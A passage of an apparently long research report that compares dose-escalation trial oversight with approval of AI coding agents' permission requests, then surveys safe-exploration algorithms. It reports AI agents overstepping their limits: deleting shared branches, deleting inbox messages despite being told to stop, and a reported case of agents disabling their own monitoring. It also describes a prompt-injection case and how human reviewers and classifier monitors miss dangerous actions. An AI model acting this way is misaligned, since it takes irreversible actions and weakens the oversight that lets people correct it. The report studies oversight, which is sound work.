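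Committees can also consider information the model leaves out. *Practicalities in running early-phase trials using the time-to-event continual reassessment method* warns investigators never to follow the model blindly and gives the example of severe difficulty swallowing, which is so common when lung cancer patients receive chemotherapy and radiotherapy together that trials usually don't count it as a DLT. But if every patient at one dose had it, the dose might be too high, and a model that uses only DLTs would not detect this.

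In a trial of the cancer drug AZD4547 in Japanese patients, no patient in any of the four cohorts had a dose-limiting toxicity, so a 3+3 rule would have raised the dose again. According to *Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of the fibroblast growth factor receptor inhibitor AZD4547*, the project team decided not to go from 160 to 240 mg once a day, partly because of results from a separate study in Western patients. The trial therefore ended without finding a maximum tolerated dose.

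Nobody seems to have published a count of how often committees choose a different dose from the one the model recommends. In the known cases, committees were mostly more cautious than the model, as when the ssHHT investigators refused a twelvefold increase. The closest available figures are for departures from planned cohort size. *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* found that only 10 of 45 trials had kept to their planned size. Another 57 trials had not published enough detail to check.

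Doctors can also influence a trial without changing the dose. In a survey of 78 cancer doctors, *Untenable dosing* found that 62% change which patients they select during a trial in response to toxicity. If they choose healthier patients after a DLT, the next cohort may do better even though the dose is no safer. Of the doctors surveyed, 87% would prefer only 5 to 10% of patients to have severe side effects, which is well below the usual DLT targets. Wheeler and colleagues mention trials with targets as high as 40%. Some doctors may therefore be overseeing trials whose targets they consider too high.

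### How users of coding agents answer

A trial of 30 to 50 patients in cohorts of three needs only 10 to 17 committee decisions. A coding agent can ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

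A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they object when they are paying attention. A better test is to show people requests known to be dangerous.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may have occurred because people who approve without reading get through requests faster,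 and so were more likely to reach 50.

Two other studies found much better results. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to review requests from a simulated agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent sometimes went beyond its task, for example by reading private messages.

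| Study | Reviewers | Requests they should have refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, basic prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 per session | 14% |

The studies differ in many ways, so the table is not a controlled comparison. But people are likely to stay more alert when a third or half of the requests are bad than when a whole session contains only one. Real coding sessions are probably more like Anthropic's test in this respect. However, Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, and the company was using the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own classifier.

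People's reports about themselves are more favourable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them, and 21% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so they may pay more attention when the stakes are higher.

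Missed dangers also weaken any rule that counts approvals. Taneja and Weber's figure of 59 approvals in a row, for a tolerable failure rate of 5%, assumes that the reviewer rejects every bad proposal. If 5% of an agent's proposals are bad and the reviewer catches 13.6% of those, the reviewer will reject only 0.68% of all proposals. Unless failures come to light in some other way, the operator would then need 440 approvals in a row for the same confidence.

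### What the overseer sees

A trial committee receives a report that combines all participants' results, while a permission request often shows a single command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents caused with files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not include enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

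Sometimes an overseer can't tell that an action is harmful even from the exact command. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the request is harmful only because of the file's contents.

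Hossain and colleagues tested what would help by giving each of 80 people one of four versions of the approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
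| The same information, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking the relevant steps may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the basic one. At 100 requests a day, reviewing would take 55 minutes instead of 27.

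Letting people set rules in advance did not work well in Yan's study, though it could save time. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the simulated day. They approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the agent's task, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action separately.

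Some of this difference arises because "never" rules removed requests from the count, leaving the requests of more permissive people. But even with those blocked actions included, the group with rules stopped only 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% in the other group. The reason isn't clear, but people may have felt they had already dealt with the risk by setting the rules.

Narrower permissions may be more useful. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they click "Always Allow" just to get rid of requests, and only three said they read them carefully. The paper's system limits each "Always Allow" to a boundary, such as one folder or one company's email addresses. Users can still approve without reading, but doing so permits less.

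### Misread permission

Claude Code's auto mode hands the approval decision to a classifier, as Saunders and colleagues did in 2017. This classifier is a language model that follows written rules, whereas theirs copied one overseer's decisions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence the result. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

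In the test with 1,053 planted commands, the classifier blocked 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed only six that the testers had caught. An earlier version did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, missing 17% of them. Anthropic concedes that someone who carefully reviews every action may be safer without the classifier.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which can permanently overwrite earlier work.

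Agents can also mistake an instruction for permission to do more than the user intended. When a user asked Claude to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code), it deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

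Explicitly telling an agent to ask first doesn't always help. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The instruction was only text for the agent to interpret, with no separate software to enforce it.

Dose-escalation trials leave much less room for misunderstanding what has been approved. When a committee approves an increase, it approves a particular dose for a particular cohort, and the investigators need a new decision before raising the dose again. A user who asks an agent to clean up old branches has not specified which branches it may delete, or whether it may delete them permanently.

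## Constrained reinforcement learning and safe bandits

An operator can set a numerical limit on harm and let the agent learn to stay within it, instead of approving or rejecting each action. Researchers call this constrained reinforcement learning. Some methods keep the agent within the limit only once it has finished learning, while others try to do so from the first step, as a dose-escalation trial must.

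### Putting a price on harm

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which consists of:

- a set of states s and a set of actions a
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward r(s, a)
- a cost c(s, a), which the system records separately from the reward
- a limit d on the total cost.

The agent looks for a policy that solves

maximise E[sum of rewards] subject to E[sum of costs] ≤ d

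The sums run over one episode, such as a day's work, and E is the average over all the ways that episode could turn out by chance.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), an early set of test environments for such agents, illustrates the idea with a driverless car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers fix the fine at the start, and if they set it too low, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In constrained reinforcement learning, they choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

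The Lagrangian method makes this adjustment by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost, C.
2. Change the fine from λ to λ + η × (C − d), or to zero if the result is negative. The number η sets how fast the fine moves.
3. Improve the policy, treating reward − λ × cost as the new reward.

Suppose the car can drive fast, earning 12 a day with an average of 0.5 collisions, or slowly, earning 8 with none. The limit is 0.1 collisions a day. Driving fast earns more after fines as long as the fine per collision is below 8. If the fine starts at 0 and η is 2, each fast day adds 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8 to it, so the car drives fast for ten days before the fine reaches 8. It has five collisions on average in that time, although the limit allows only one.

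From then on, each slow day lowers the fine by 0.2. The car settles into a cycle of one fast day and four slow ones, which averages 0.1 collisions a day. This meets the limit, but on every fifth day the car's collision rate is five times the limit.

The method relies on early violations to raise the fine. Unless the fine has been reset to zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the total excess so far. For the fine to climb from 0 to 8 with η at 2, the car must have four collisions more than the limit allows. A larger η would shorten this period, but it would also make the fine swing more with collision counts, which depend partly on luck. The designers could also start with a high fine and let it fall, much as a trial starts with a low dose. But they would then need to know roughly how high the fine should be, and the method is attractive because it doesn't otherwise require them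 to know this.

OpenAI tested the Lagrangian method on simulated robots that had to reach goals without running into obstacles. To its surprise, the method did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate algorithm designed to stay within the limit at each update. OpenAI also proposed comparing algorithms by their average rate of safety violations over the whole of training, because an algorithm with few violations at the end may have had many at the start.

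### What an average hides

Suppose one car gets a scratch, with a cost of 1, on one day in ten. Another has a crash, with a cost of 1,000, on one day in 10,000. Both average a cost of 0.1 a day, so both satisfy a CMDP's limit of 0.1.

The second car is also likely to look perfect during training. Its probability of going 1,000 days without a crash is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. In that case, the algorithm measures a cost of zero every day, and a fine that starts at zero stays at zero.

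A different measure of risk can distinguish the two cars. *ESCADA*, a paper on dosing insulin by Demirel, Celik and Tekin, mentions several, including conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst cases. Over the worst 1% of days, the average cost is 1 for the first car and 10 for the second. But to calculate this, somebody has to know that the crash is possible, and they would not learn that from 1,000 days without one.

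Trials that count only DLTs have a similar limitation, since a fatal reaction and a severe rash can each count as one DLT. But a safety committee reviews each case, and a single death would normally stop the trial whatever the DLT rate.

### Starting from a policy that is already safe

Some algorithms keep every episode within the limit, provided the designers already have a safe policy. The agent runs that policy most of the time and tries something else only as often as a pessimistic estimate of the cost permits.

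In the driving example, slow driving is the safe policy. Before the car has driven fast, the designers might assume the worst, say one collision a day. If the car drives fast on a random 10% of days, it will have at most 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 expected collisions a day, which is within the limit. As fast days accumulate, the pessimistic estimate falls towards the true 0.5, and the car can drive fast up to 20% of the time. It ends up with the same mix as under the Lagrangian method, without the ten bad days at the start.

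In general, if the safe policy has an expected cost of c₀ and the pessimistic estimate for the new one is U, the agent can try the new policy with probability

(d − c₀) / (U − c₀)

If slow driving caused 0.05 collisions a day, this probability would start at 5%. If it caused 0.1, the probability would be zero and the car could never learn anything new. For the car to learn, the safe policy therefore has to be safer than the limit requires.

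Theorists sometimes call such results "zero violation", but this means only that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and the car still has collisions. The method also needs every episode to start from the same state, with an intact car in the same garage.

An alternative for systems that nobody can reset is to allow only policies that can, with high probability, return from any state they visit. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) note in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* that such a policy doesn't always exist, and that the algorithms are much more complex and aren't guaranteed to find a good policy. The researchers studied a simpler problem instead.

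### SafeOpt: expanding from a safe start

The simpler problem is a bandit, in which the agent chooses repeatedly but its choices don't change the situation it faces next. Most dose-escalation designs assume the same, because each new patient is unaffected by earlier patients' doses.

Sui and colleagues' algorithm, SafeOpt, searches for the setting x with the highest value of an unknown function f(x), without ever testing a setting where f(x) is below a threshold h. It starts with at least one setting known to be safe. After each noisy measurement, it updates a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves that gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for every setting. The estimate and standard deviation determine a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) on f(x).

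SafeOpt also assumes that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. It adds a new setting x′ to its safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

Suppose a robot arm's stability score must stay at or above 0, and tests at speed 10 show a score between 5 and 7. If the score can fall by at most 2 for each extra unit of speed, every speed up to 12.5 is safe to try. If more tests at speed 10 raise the lower bound to 5.8, the safe range extends to 12.9.

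SafeOpt chooses among settings in the safe set that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the set. It tests the one whose value is most uncertain. A rule that always tested the most promising safe setting would neglect unpromising ones at the edge of the set and could miss better settings beyond them, as happened in some of Sui and colleagues' simulations.

SafeOpt guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every setting it tests is safe and that it eventually finds one almost as good as the best it could safely reach. It cannot cross a gap of unsafe settings. If speeds from 14 to 16 are dangerous, a search that starts below 14 will never test speed 18, even if 18 is excellent.

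SafeOpt's δ covers the whole run, unlike EWOC's feasibility bound. Sui and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting can be painful. They also tested it on film ratings, where the aim was to avoid recommending any film rated below the average. It explored much of the safe range in both tests, but on very rare occasions it made unsafe film recommendations.

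### A constant that nobody knows

The bounds ℓ(x) and u(x) are valid only if the user supplies another number, B, an upper limit on what mathematicians call the function's norm. The norm is large if the function bends sharply or often. In recent versions of the theory, the distance from the best estimate to either bound is

(B + a term for measurement noise) × standard deviation

If B is too small, the bounds are too narrow, and SafeOpt will treat unsafe settings as safe.

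In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the expression in brackets with a convenient constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. The guarantee no longer holds with such a constant, so they tested whether this matters by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function, with random safe starting points.

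| How the width of the bounds was set | Runs that tested an unsafe setting, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| The usual constant, 2 | 2,862 |
| The formula, with a norm a quarter of the true one | 1,338 |
| The formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The last two rows used δ = 0.01, so at most about 100 failures would have been acceptable. The theorem holds up well when its assumptions are true. But Fiedler and colleagues could supply the true norm only because they had built the function themselves. They reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that converts realistic knowledge of a problem into a number.

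Choosing a very large B for safety doesn't solve this, because the bounds may become so wide that SafeOpt never leaves its starting set. Users also have little idea what counts as large, and they can't experiment to find a good value because they need to avoid running experiments with the wrong one.

Fiedler and colleagues' remedy, LoSBO, bases its safety rule only on the latest measurement, a limit E on the measurement error, and L, so it doesn't need the norm. If the arm scores 6 at speed 10, with E at 0.5 and L at 2, then speeds up to 10 + 5.5/2 = 12.75 are safe. This guarantee is certain rather than probable, as long as E and L are correct. However, no theorem shows that LoSBO finds a good setting.

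L may be easier to think about than the norm because it is the steepest slope the function can have, and an engineer may know how sensitive a machine is. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. In the robot example, if the score could fall by 4 per unit of speed instead of the assumed 2, a score of 6 at speed 10 could become −4 at speed 12.5.

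Others have tried to estimate the norm during the run. *PACSBO* (2024) does this separately for different regions so the algorithm can explore faster where the function looks smooth. The 2025 paper on reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces proves a safety guarantee for an algorithm that uses an estimated norm. An estimate based on tested settings still needs an assumption about how untested settings resemble them. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a follow-up to Fiedler and colleagues' work, concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm.

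A first-in-human trial would have the same difficulty. In simulations by Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, the same overdose raised the DLT probability about four times as much for one imaginary drug as for another, and investigators cannot know beforehand which kind of drug they have. EWOC does not need a maximum slope because it puts a prior on the dose-toxicity curve, but its guarantee then depends on that prior.

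Insulin is an easier case because doctors have long used it. Demirel and colleagues adapt SafeOpt's rule to choose doses that keep a patient's blood glucose between a lower and an upper limit. They can set L well above a known factor for how glucose responds to insulin. They also assume a set of safe starting doses for every combination of patient and meal. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every dose is safe.

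To apply SafeOpt to an AI agent's permissions, an operator would first need a distance between permission levels. It is hard to say how far "send an email" is from "draft an email", or how much the failure rate could change between them. One unit on a scale the operator made up has no fixed meaning, so neither does a limit on how much the failure rate can change per unit.

### Thompson sampling for dose-finding

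Bandit algorithms are normally used to find the option with the highest payoff, whereas a dose-escalation trial is meant to find the MTD. Aziz and colleagues chose Thompson sampling because it works with either goal. The algorithm draws one random set of DLT rates from the posterior and gives the next patient the dose that would be the MTD if those rates were correct. A dose with a 20% posterior probability of being the MTD therefore has a 20% chance of being given next. The CRM always picks the dose currently estimated to be the MTD.

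Aziz and colleagues prove that for the simplest version, which gives each dose a separate uniform prior, the expected number of patients who receive a wrong dose grows only logarithmically with the total number of patients. No design that does well on every possible drug can improve on this rate.

The result has little bearing on a real trial. In the earlier five-dose example, θ is 0.30, the MTD has a DLT rate of 0.28, and the fifth dose has a rate of 0.45. The main term in the limit on patients who receive the fifth dose is about 27 × log n. In a trial of 36 patients, that comes to 98, which is more than the number of patients in the trial. The trial would need about 2,100 patients before the term fell to 10% of that number. Aziz and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their limit on the chance of choosing the wrong dose.

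They then simulated 2,000 trials for each of nine hypothetical drugs. Each trial had six doses, θ = 0.30, and 36 patients in cohorts of three. Every version of Thompson sampling except the simplest used a two-parameter curve to link the doses. The figures below are averages of their published results. The second column leaves out one drug whose MTD was the highest dose.

| Design | Trials that chose the MTD | Patients given an overdose |
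|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 33% | Not reported |
| CRM | 56% | 30% |
| Thompson sampling, separate uniform priors | 26% | 42% |
| Thompson sampling, linked doses | 55% | 33% |
| Linked doses, estimated DLT rate kept close to that of the CRM's choice | 57% | 27% |
| Linked doses, very toxic doses excluded | 54% | 18% |

The version with the theorem did worst. It was even worse than 3+3 at finding the MTD, because it learns about each dose separately and 36 patients are too few for that. The versions that did well have no such theorem.

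The last version gave by far the fewest overdoses and found the MTD almost as often as the CRM. It never skips an untested dose, and it excludes any dose with more than an 80% posterior probability of being an overdose. This limit is much looser than EWOC's, yet in these simulations the design cut overdoses by two-fifths compared with the CRM. Part of the improvement probably comes from the rule against skipping doses, which the simulations don't test separately.

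### SEEDA: a limit on the trial's average toxicity

*Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, by Cong Shen and colleagues, brings dose-finding closer to a CMDP. Their algorithm, SEEDA, tries to help as many patients as possible during the trial, on condition that

P(average DLT rate over all n patients ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm models toxicity with a one-parameter curve and makes no assumption about how benefit changes with dose. For each patient, it picks the dose with the highest optimistic estimate of benefit among those it classifies as admissible.

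SafeOpt admits a setting only when a pessimistic estimate shows that it is safe, whereas SEEDA uses an optimistic estimate. SEEDA adds its margin for uncertainty to the curve's parameter in the direction that makes every dose look less toxic, so a dose stays admissible until the evidence against it is fairly strong. The trial is therefore unlikely to exclude a good dose, but patients receive toxic doses while the evidence accumulates.

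The algorithm also begins by giving every dose once, including the highest, which no real first-in-human trial would do. In one of Shen and colleagues' simulations, the two highest of five doses had DLT rates of 60% and 80%. If one patient received each, the chance of at least one DLT would be 92%.

Shen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average DLT rate of the doses given exceeds θ by at most a small margin. They also prove that the expected number of patients given doses whose DLT rate is above θ stays below a constant, however long the trial lasts. Both results assume the toxicity curve has the right shape.

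A limit on the average DLT rate has the same weakness here as an average limit in a CMDP. In their main simulation, the limit θ was 35% and the DLT rates of the six doses were 1%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 60%. A trial that gave half its patients the lowest dose and half the highest would have an average rate of 30.5%, which is within the limit, even though half the patients would have a 60% chance of a DLT.

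Shen and colleagues simulated each design 1,000 times. Each simulated trial had 300 cohorts of three patients, or 900 people, roughly 20 to 30 times the size of a normal first-in-human trial. The benefit levelled off at the third dose, which was therefore the best choice.

| Design | Trials that chose the third dose | Patients on doses with a DLT rate above 35% |
|---|---|---|
| SEEDA | 47% | 17% |
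| SEEDA, adapted for benefits that level off | 87% | 16% |
| 3+3 | 12% | 23% |
| CRM | 0% | 63% |

The comparison puts the CRM at a disadvantage because the CRM is designed to find the MTD, usually defined as the dose with a toxicity rate closest to the target θ. Here θ was 0.35, and the fifth dose was the MTD because its rate of 0.45 is closer to 0.35 than 0.20 is. The CRM chose that dose in 66% of trials, which looks dangerous here because Shen and colleagues count every dose with a toxicity rate above θ as unsafe.

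SEEDA still gave about 155 of the 900 patients a dose above θ, and about 46 of them received the dose with a 60% DLT rate. In the simulation with rates of 60% and 80%, each of those doses went to only one cohort in 300 (0.33% of patients), during the compulsory first round. SEEDA seems to avoid doses far above the limit much better than doses slightly above it.

### Choosing the best of several drugs safely

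Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, study a trial that compares several drugs, each of which may need a different dose. Each drug has a known safe starting dose. The aim is to find the drug that works best at its highest safe dose, without giving anyone an unsafe dose.

In their first version, both benefit and toxicity are proportional to the dose. Suppose the toxicity score must not exceed 30, and tests at 10 mg show that the score rises by between 0.8 and 1.2 per milligram. The algorithm uses the higher figure, 1.2, and raises the dose to 30/1.2 = 25 mg. The same measurement error changes the slope estimate less at 25 mg than at 10 mg, so the next estimate is more precise and the dose can get closer to the limit. The algorithm drops a drug once its highest plausible benefit is below another drug's lowest.

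With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds the best drug and gives only safe doses. It uses close to the minimum number of tests that an algorithm would need even if it knew the safe doses in advance, apart from terms that depend mainly on how low the starting doses are.

The second version assumes only that benefit and toxicity don't fall as the dose rises, and that toxicity rises by at most a known amount per unit of dose. Like SafeOpt, it therefore needs a known constant. It also has to exceed the toxicity limit slightly. To reject a drug, the algorithm needs an upper bound on the drug's benefit at its highest safe dose, which it gets by testing just above that dose. Wang and colleagues let the user choose how large this overshoot can be, but a smaller one requires more tests.

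They compared this version with SafeOpt in simulations of 3 to 20 drugs, repeated 20 times. Both always found the best drug and neither gave an unsafe dose, but the new algorithm needed about half as many tests. SafeOpt wasted many tests finding the exact safe limit for drugs that were clearly inferior. The simulated drugs were fairly easy to tell apart, and each test measured toxicity on a continuous scale. A trial that records only whether each patient had a DLT would provide less information per patient.

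### The guarantees side by side

The table compares these guarantees with those of EWOC and of the agents that ask a mentor. Each guarantee holds only if every assumption listed for that method in the last column is true.

| Method | What it bounds | Over what period | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWOC | Probability that a dose is above the MTD | The next patient | The prior and the curve are right |
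| Lagrangian method | Average cost | The long run, after early violations | Learning settles down; the recorded cost reflects the real harm |
| Known safe policy with resets | Expected cost | Every episode, with high probability | The safe policy is well within the limit; every episode starts afresh |
| SafeOpt | Probability of testing any unsafe setting | The whole run | A safe start; known limits on the slope and the norm |
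| LoSBO | Unsafe settings, with certainty | The whole run | A safe start; known limits on the slope and the measurement error |
| Thompson sampling, separate priors | Expected number of patients on each wrong dose | The whole trial, but useful only for thousands of patients | Each dose has a fixed DLT rate |
| SEEDA | Average DLT rate, with a small margin | The whole trial, with high probability | The curve has the right shape; every dose can be given once |
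| Wang and colleagues, proportional version | Probability of giving any unsafe dose | The whole run | A safe starting dose for each drug; effects proportional to dose |
| Mentor algorithms | Depending on the paper, regret, the extra risk of catastrophe, or the chance of causing a new kind of event | The whole run | A safe mentor who answers at once; either the true environment is among the agent's models or the agent can measure similarity |

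## How many patients, steps and questions each method needs

A dose-escalation trial chooses a dose after treating a few dozen patients. In a run of a million steps, the 2024 algorithm by Plaut and colleagues would ask its mentor at least 100,000 questions on average. An operator who wants evidence that an agent does harm less than once in 10,000 actions needs about 30,000 harmless actions in a row. The numbers differ this much mainly because some harms are far rarer than others, and because one result reveals more about other choices in some settings.

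### What a few dozen patients can show

Nobody learns the true MTD at the end of a real trial, so statisticians test designs on simulated drugs whose DLT rates they have chosen. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) compared eleven designs on three such drugs, with a target DLT rate of 20%. The third dose was always the MTD, with a true rate of exactly 20%, but the drugs differed in how sharply the risk rose around that dose. The DLT rates at the second and fourth doses were 4% and 71% on the steep curve, 6% and 42% on the medium one, and 9% and 34% on the shallow one.

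The table gives the share of trials that found the MTD and the average share of patients who received an overdose. The mTPI is the older interval design described earlier.

| Design | Steep: found MTD | Steep: overdosed | Medium: found MTD | Medium: overdosed | Shallow: found MTD | Shallow: overdosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 68% | 18% | 49% | 23% | 37% | 24% |
| CRM | 76% | 9% | 74% | 15% | 54% | 16% |
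| EWOC | 70% | 12% | 57% | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| BOIN | 72% | 9% | 59% | 13% | 40% | 13% |
| mTPI | 76% | 10% | 63% | 18% | 45% | 19% |

The 3+3 trials ended after 13 to 15 patients on average, while the others had 21 or 24, so some of the gap in accuracy is due to sample size. The 5+5 rule, a larger version of 3+3, treats five patients at a dose and adds five more if one or two of them have DLTs. It used 26 or 27 patients and found the MTD 58% of the time on the medium curve and 45% on the shallow one, about as often as the interval designs. The CRM still did clearly better than 5+5 on all three curves.

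The shape of the curve mattered more than the choice of design. Every design found the MTD much less often on the shallow curve, because neighbouring doses had similar toxicity and were harder to tell apart. That similarity also made choosing the dose above the MTD less harmful.

EWOC is meant to limit overdoses, but it gave more of them than the CRM, BOIN or mTPI on every curve. A likely reason is its prior. On the medium and shallow curves, the trials had seven doses, from 100 to about 1,241 units, and the MTD was 334. EWOC's usual flat prior over that range would put a 79% probability on an MTD above 334. The feasibility bound would then hold on average across drugs whose MTDs follow that prior, but the drugs in these trials were more toxic than most such drugs.

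The ranking also depends on easily overlooked settings. The CRM gave few overdoses here, but it gave the most in the simulations by Seno and colleagues. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues did not let it skip untested doses, and they describe it as typically choosing the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target but below it. Many versions choose the dose with the closest rate, even if that rate is above the target.

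Real trials are larger than these simulated ones. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite a review of 41 3+3 trials that enrolled 44 patients on average and tested a median of six doses. Starting at a low dose explains part of the difference. When the simulated 3+3 trials started three levels lower, the median size rose from 12 patients to 21, and the share of patients who received too low a dose rose from 50% to 71%. Accuracy stayed at 68%. Each extra level added about three patients, who were unlikely to benefit. Some of the 41 trials probably also treated extra patients at the chosen dose.

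In the review by Li and colleagues, 48% of dose-escalation trials published from 2020 to 2022 did not reach an MTD.

Adding patients improves a trial's success rate, but slowly. Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010) simulated trials of different sizes for the same drugs in *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies*. With a fairly steep curve and a target of 30%, going from 20 patients to 50 raised the CRM's success rate from 51% to 65%. With a nearly flat curve and a target of 20%, it rose only from 21% to 27%. *BE-BOIN*, which covers a newer design that handles late side effects and treats extra patients at lower doses, reports simulations with roughly 68 to 84 patients per trial. For a different set of drugs, the four designs it compares found the MTD 52% to 56% of the time on average.

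### Why trials can be so small

Zhou and Ji write that dose-finding trials usually enroll 10 to 50 patients, which may be too few to support a very complex model. The main designs therefore use simple models. The CRM, for example, fits a curve with one parameter to all the patients' results.

Trials can also be small because the harm they count is common. Investigators need about 35 patients to tell whether a dose has a DLT rate of 20% or 40%, if they accept a 10% chance of mistaking either rate for the other. They would need about 4,800 to distinguish 0.2% from 0.4% with the same reliability.

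Both studies need to observe a similar number of harms. With 35 patients, the expected number of DLTs is 7 at the lower rate and 14 at the higher rate. With 4,800 patients, it is about 10 and 19. Most of the information comes from the harms, so when harms are 100 times rarer, the study needs more than 100 times as many patients.

### Getting more from each patient

Researchers can learn more from the same number of patients by also using doctors' grades for side effects too mild to count as DLTs. *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* describes a version of EWOC for a 20-patient trial of the cancer drug DZ-002. This version sorts patients into those with at most mild side effects, those with moderate ones and those with DLTs.

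In one of its simulated settings, the lowest dose causes a DLT in 12% of patients and a moderate or worse side effect in 50%. If three patients receive that dose, the chance that at least one has a DLT is 32%, but the chance that at least one has a moderate or worse side effect is 88%, so investigators are much more likely to get an early warning from these side effects than from DLTs alone. In the DZ-002 trial, the first patient receives 0.8 mg/kg. The second receives 1.6 mg/kg if the first had at most mild side effects, and 1.2 mg/kg if the first had a moderate one.

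Tighiouart and Rogatko, who designed the trial, compared this method with one that ignored moderate side effects. They simulated 2,000 trials in each of nine settings. Using the grades lowered the average DLT rate in all nine, by up to three percentage points, and brought the average estimate of the MTD closer to the true value. It also reduced the share of patients overdosed in eight of the settings.

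These gains are modest, and they depend on the assumption that moderate side effects and DLTs become more likely with dose in the same way. The simulated patients followed that assumption exactly. If a drug often caused moderate nausea unrelated to its dangerous effects, the nausea would slow the trial without making it safer.

An operator could likewise count an agent's minor mistakes as well as its serious ones. This would provide evidence sooner, but only if minor mistakes become more common when serious ones do. Spelling errors in an agent's emails, for example, are probably a poor guide to whether it will email the wrong person.

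### Treating patients well while learning

In a trial, investigators want to give each patient the best dose they know of and to identify the MTD for later patients, but these aims can conflict. Azriel and colleagues prove that no design can fully achieve both if it assumes only that toxicity rises with the dose.

Their theorem is that, even in a trial that could continue forever, no design can guarantee for every rising curve that everyone from some patient onwards receives the MTD. The journal version, *The treatment versus experimentation dilemma in dose finding studies* (2011), calls this goal "infeasible". So if a design always gives the next patient its current estimate of the MTD, there is at least one rising curve for which that estimate may never settle on the right dose.

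The proof compares two drugs whose DLT rates differ at only one dose. Suppose θ is 0.30 and the first drug has rates of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.50, so its MTD is the second dose. The other drug has rates of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.32, so its MTD is the third.

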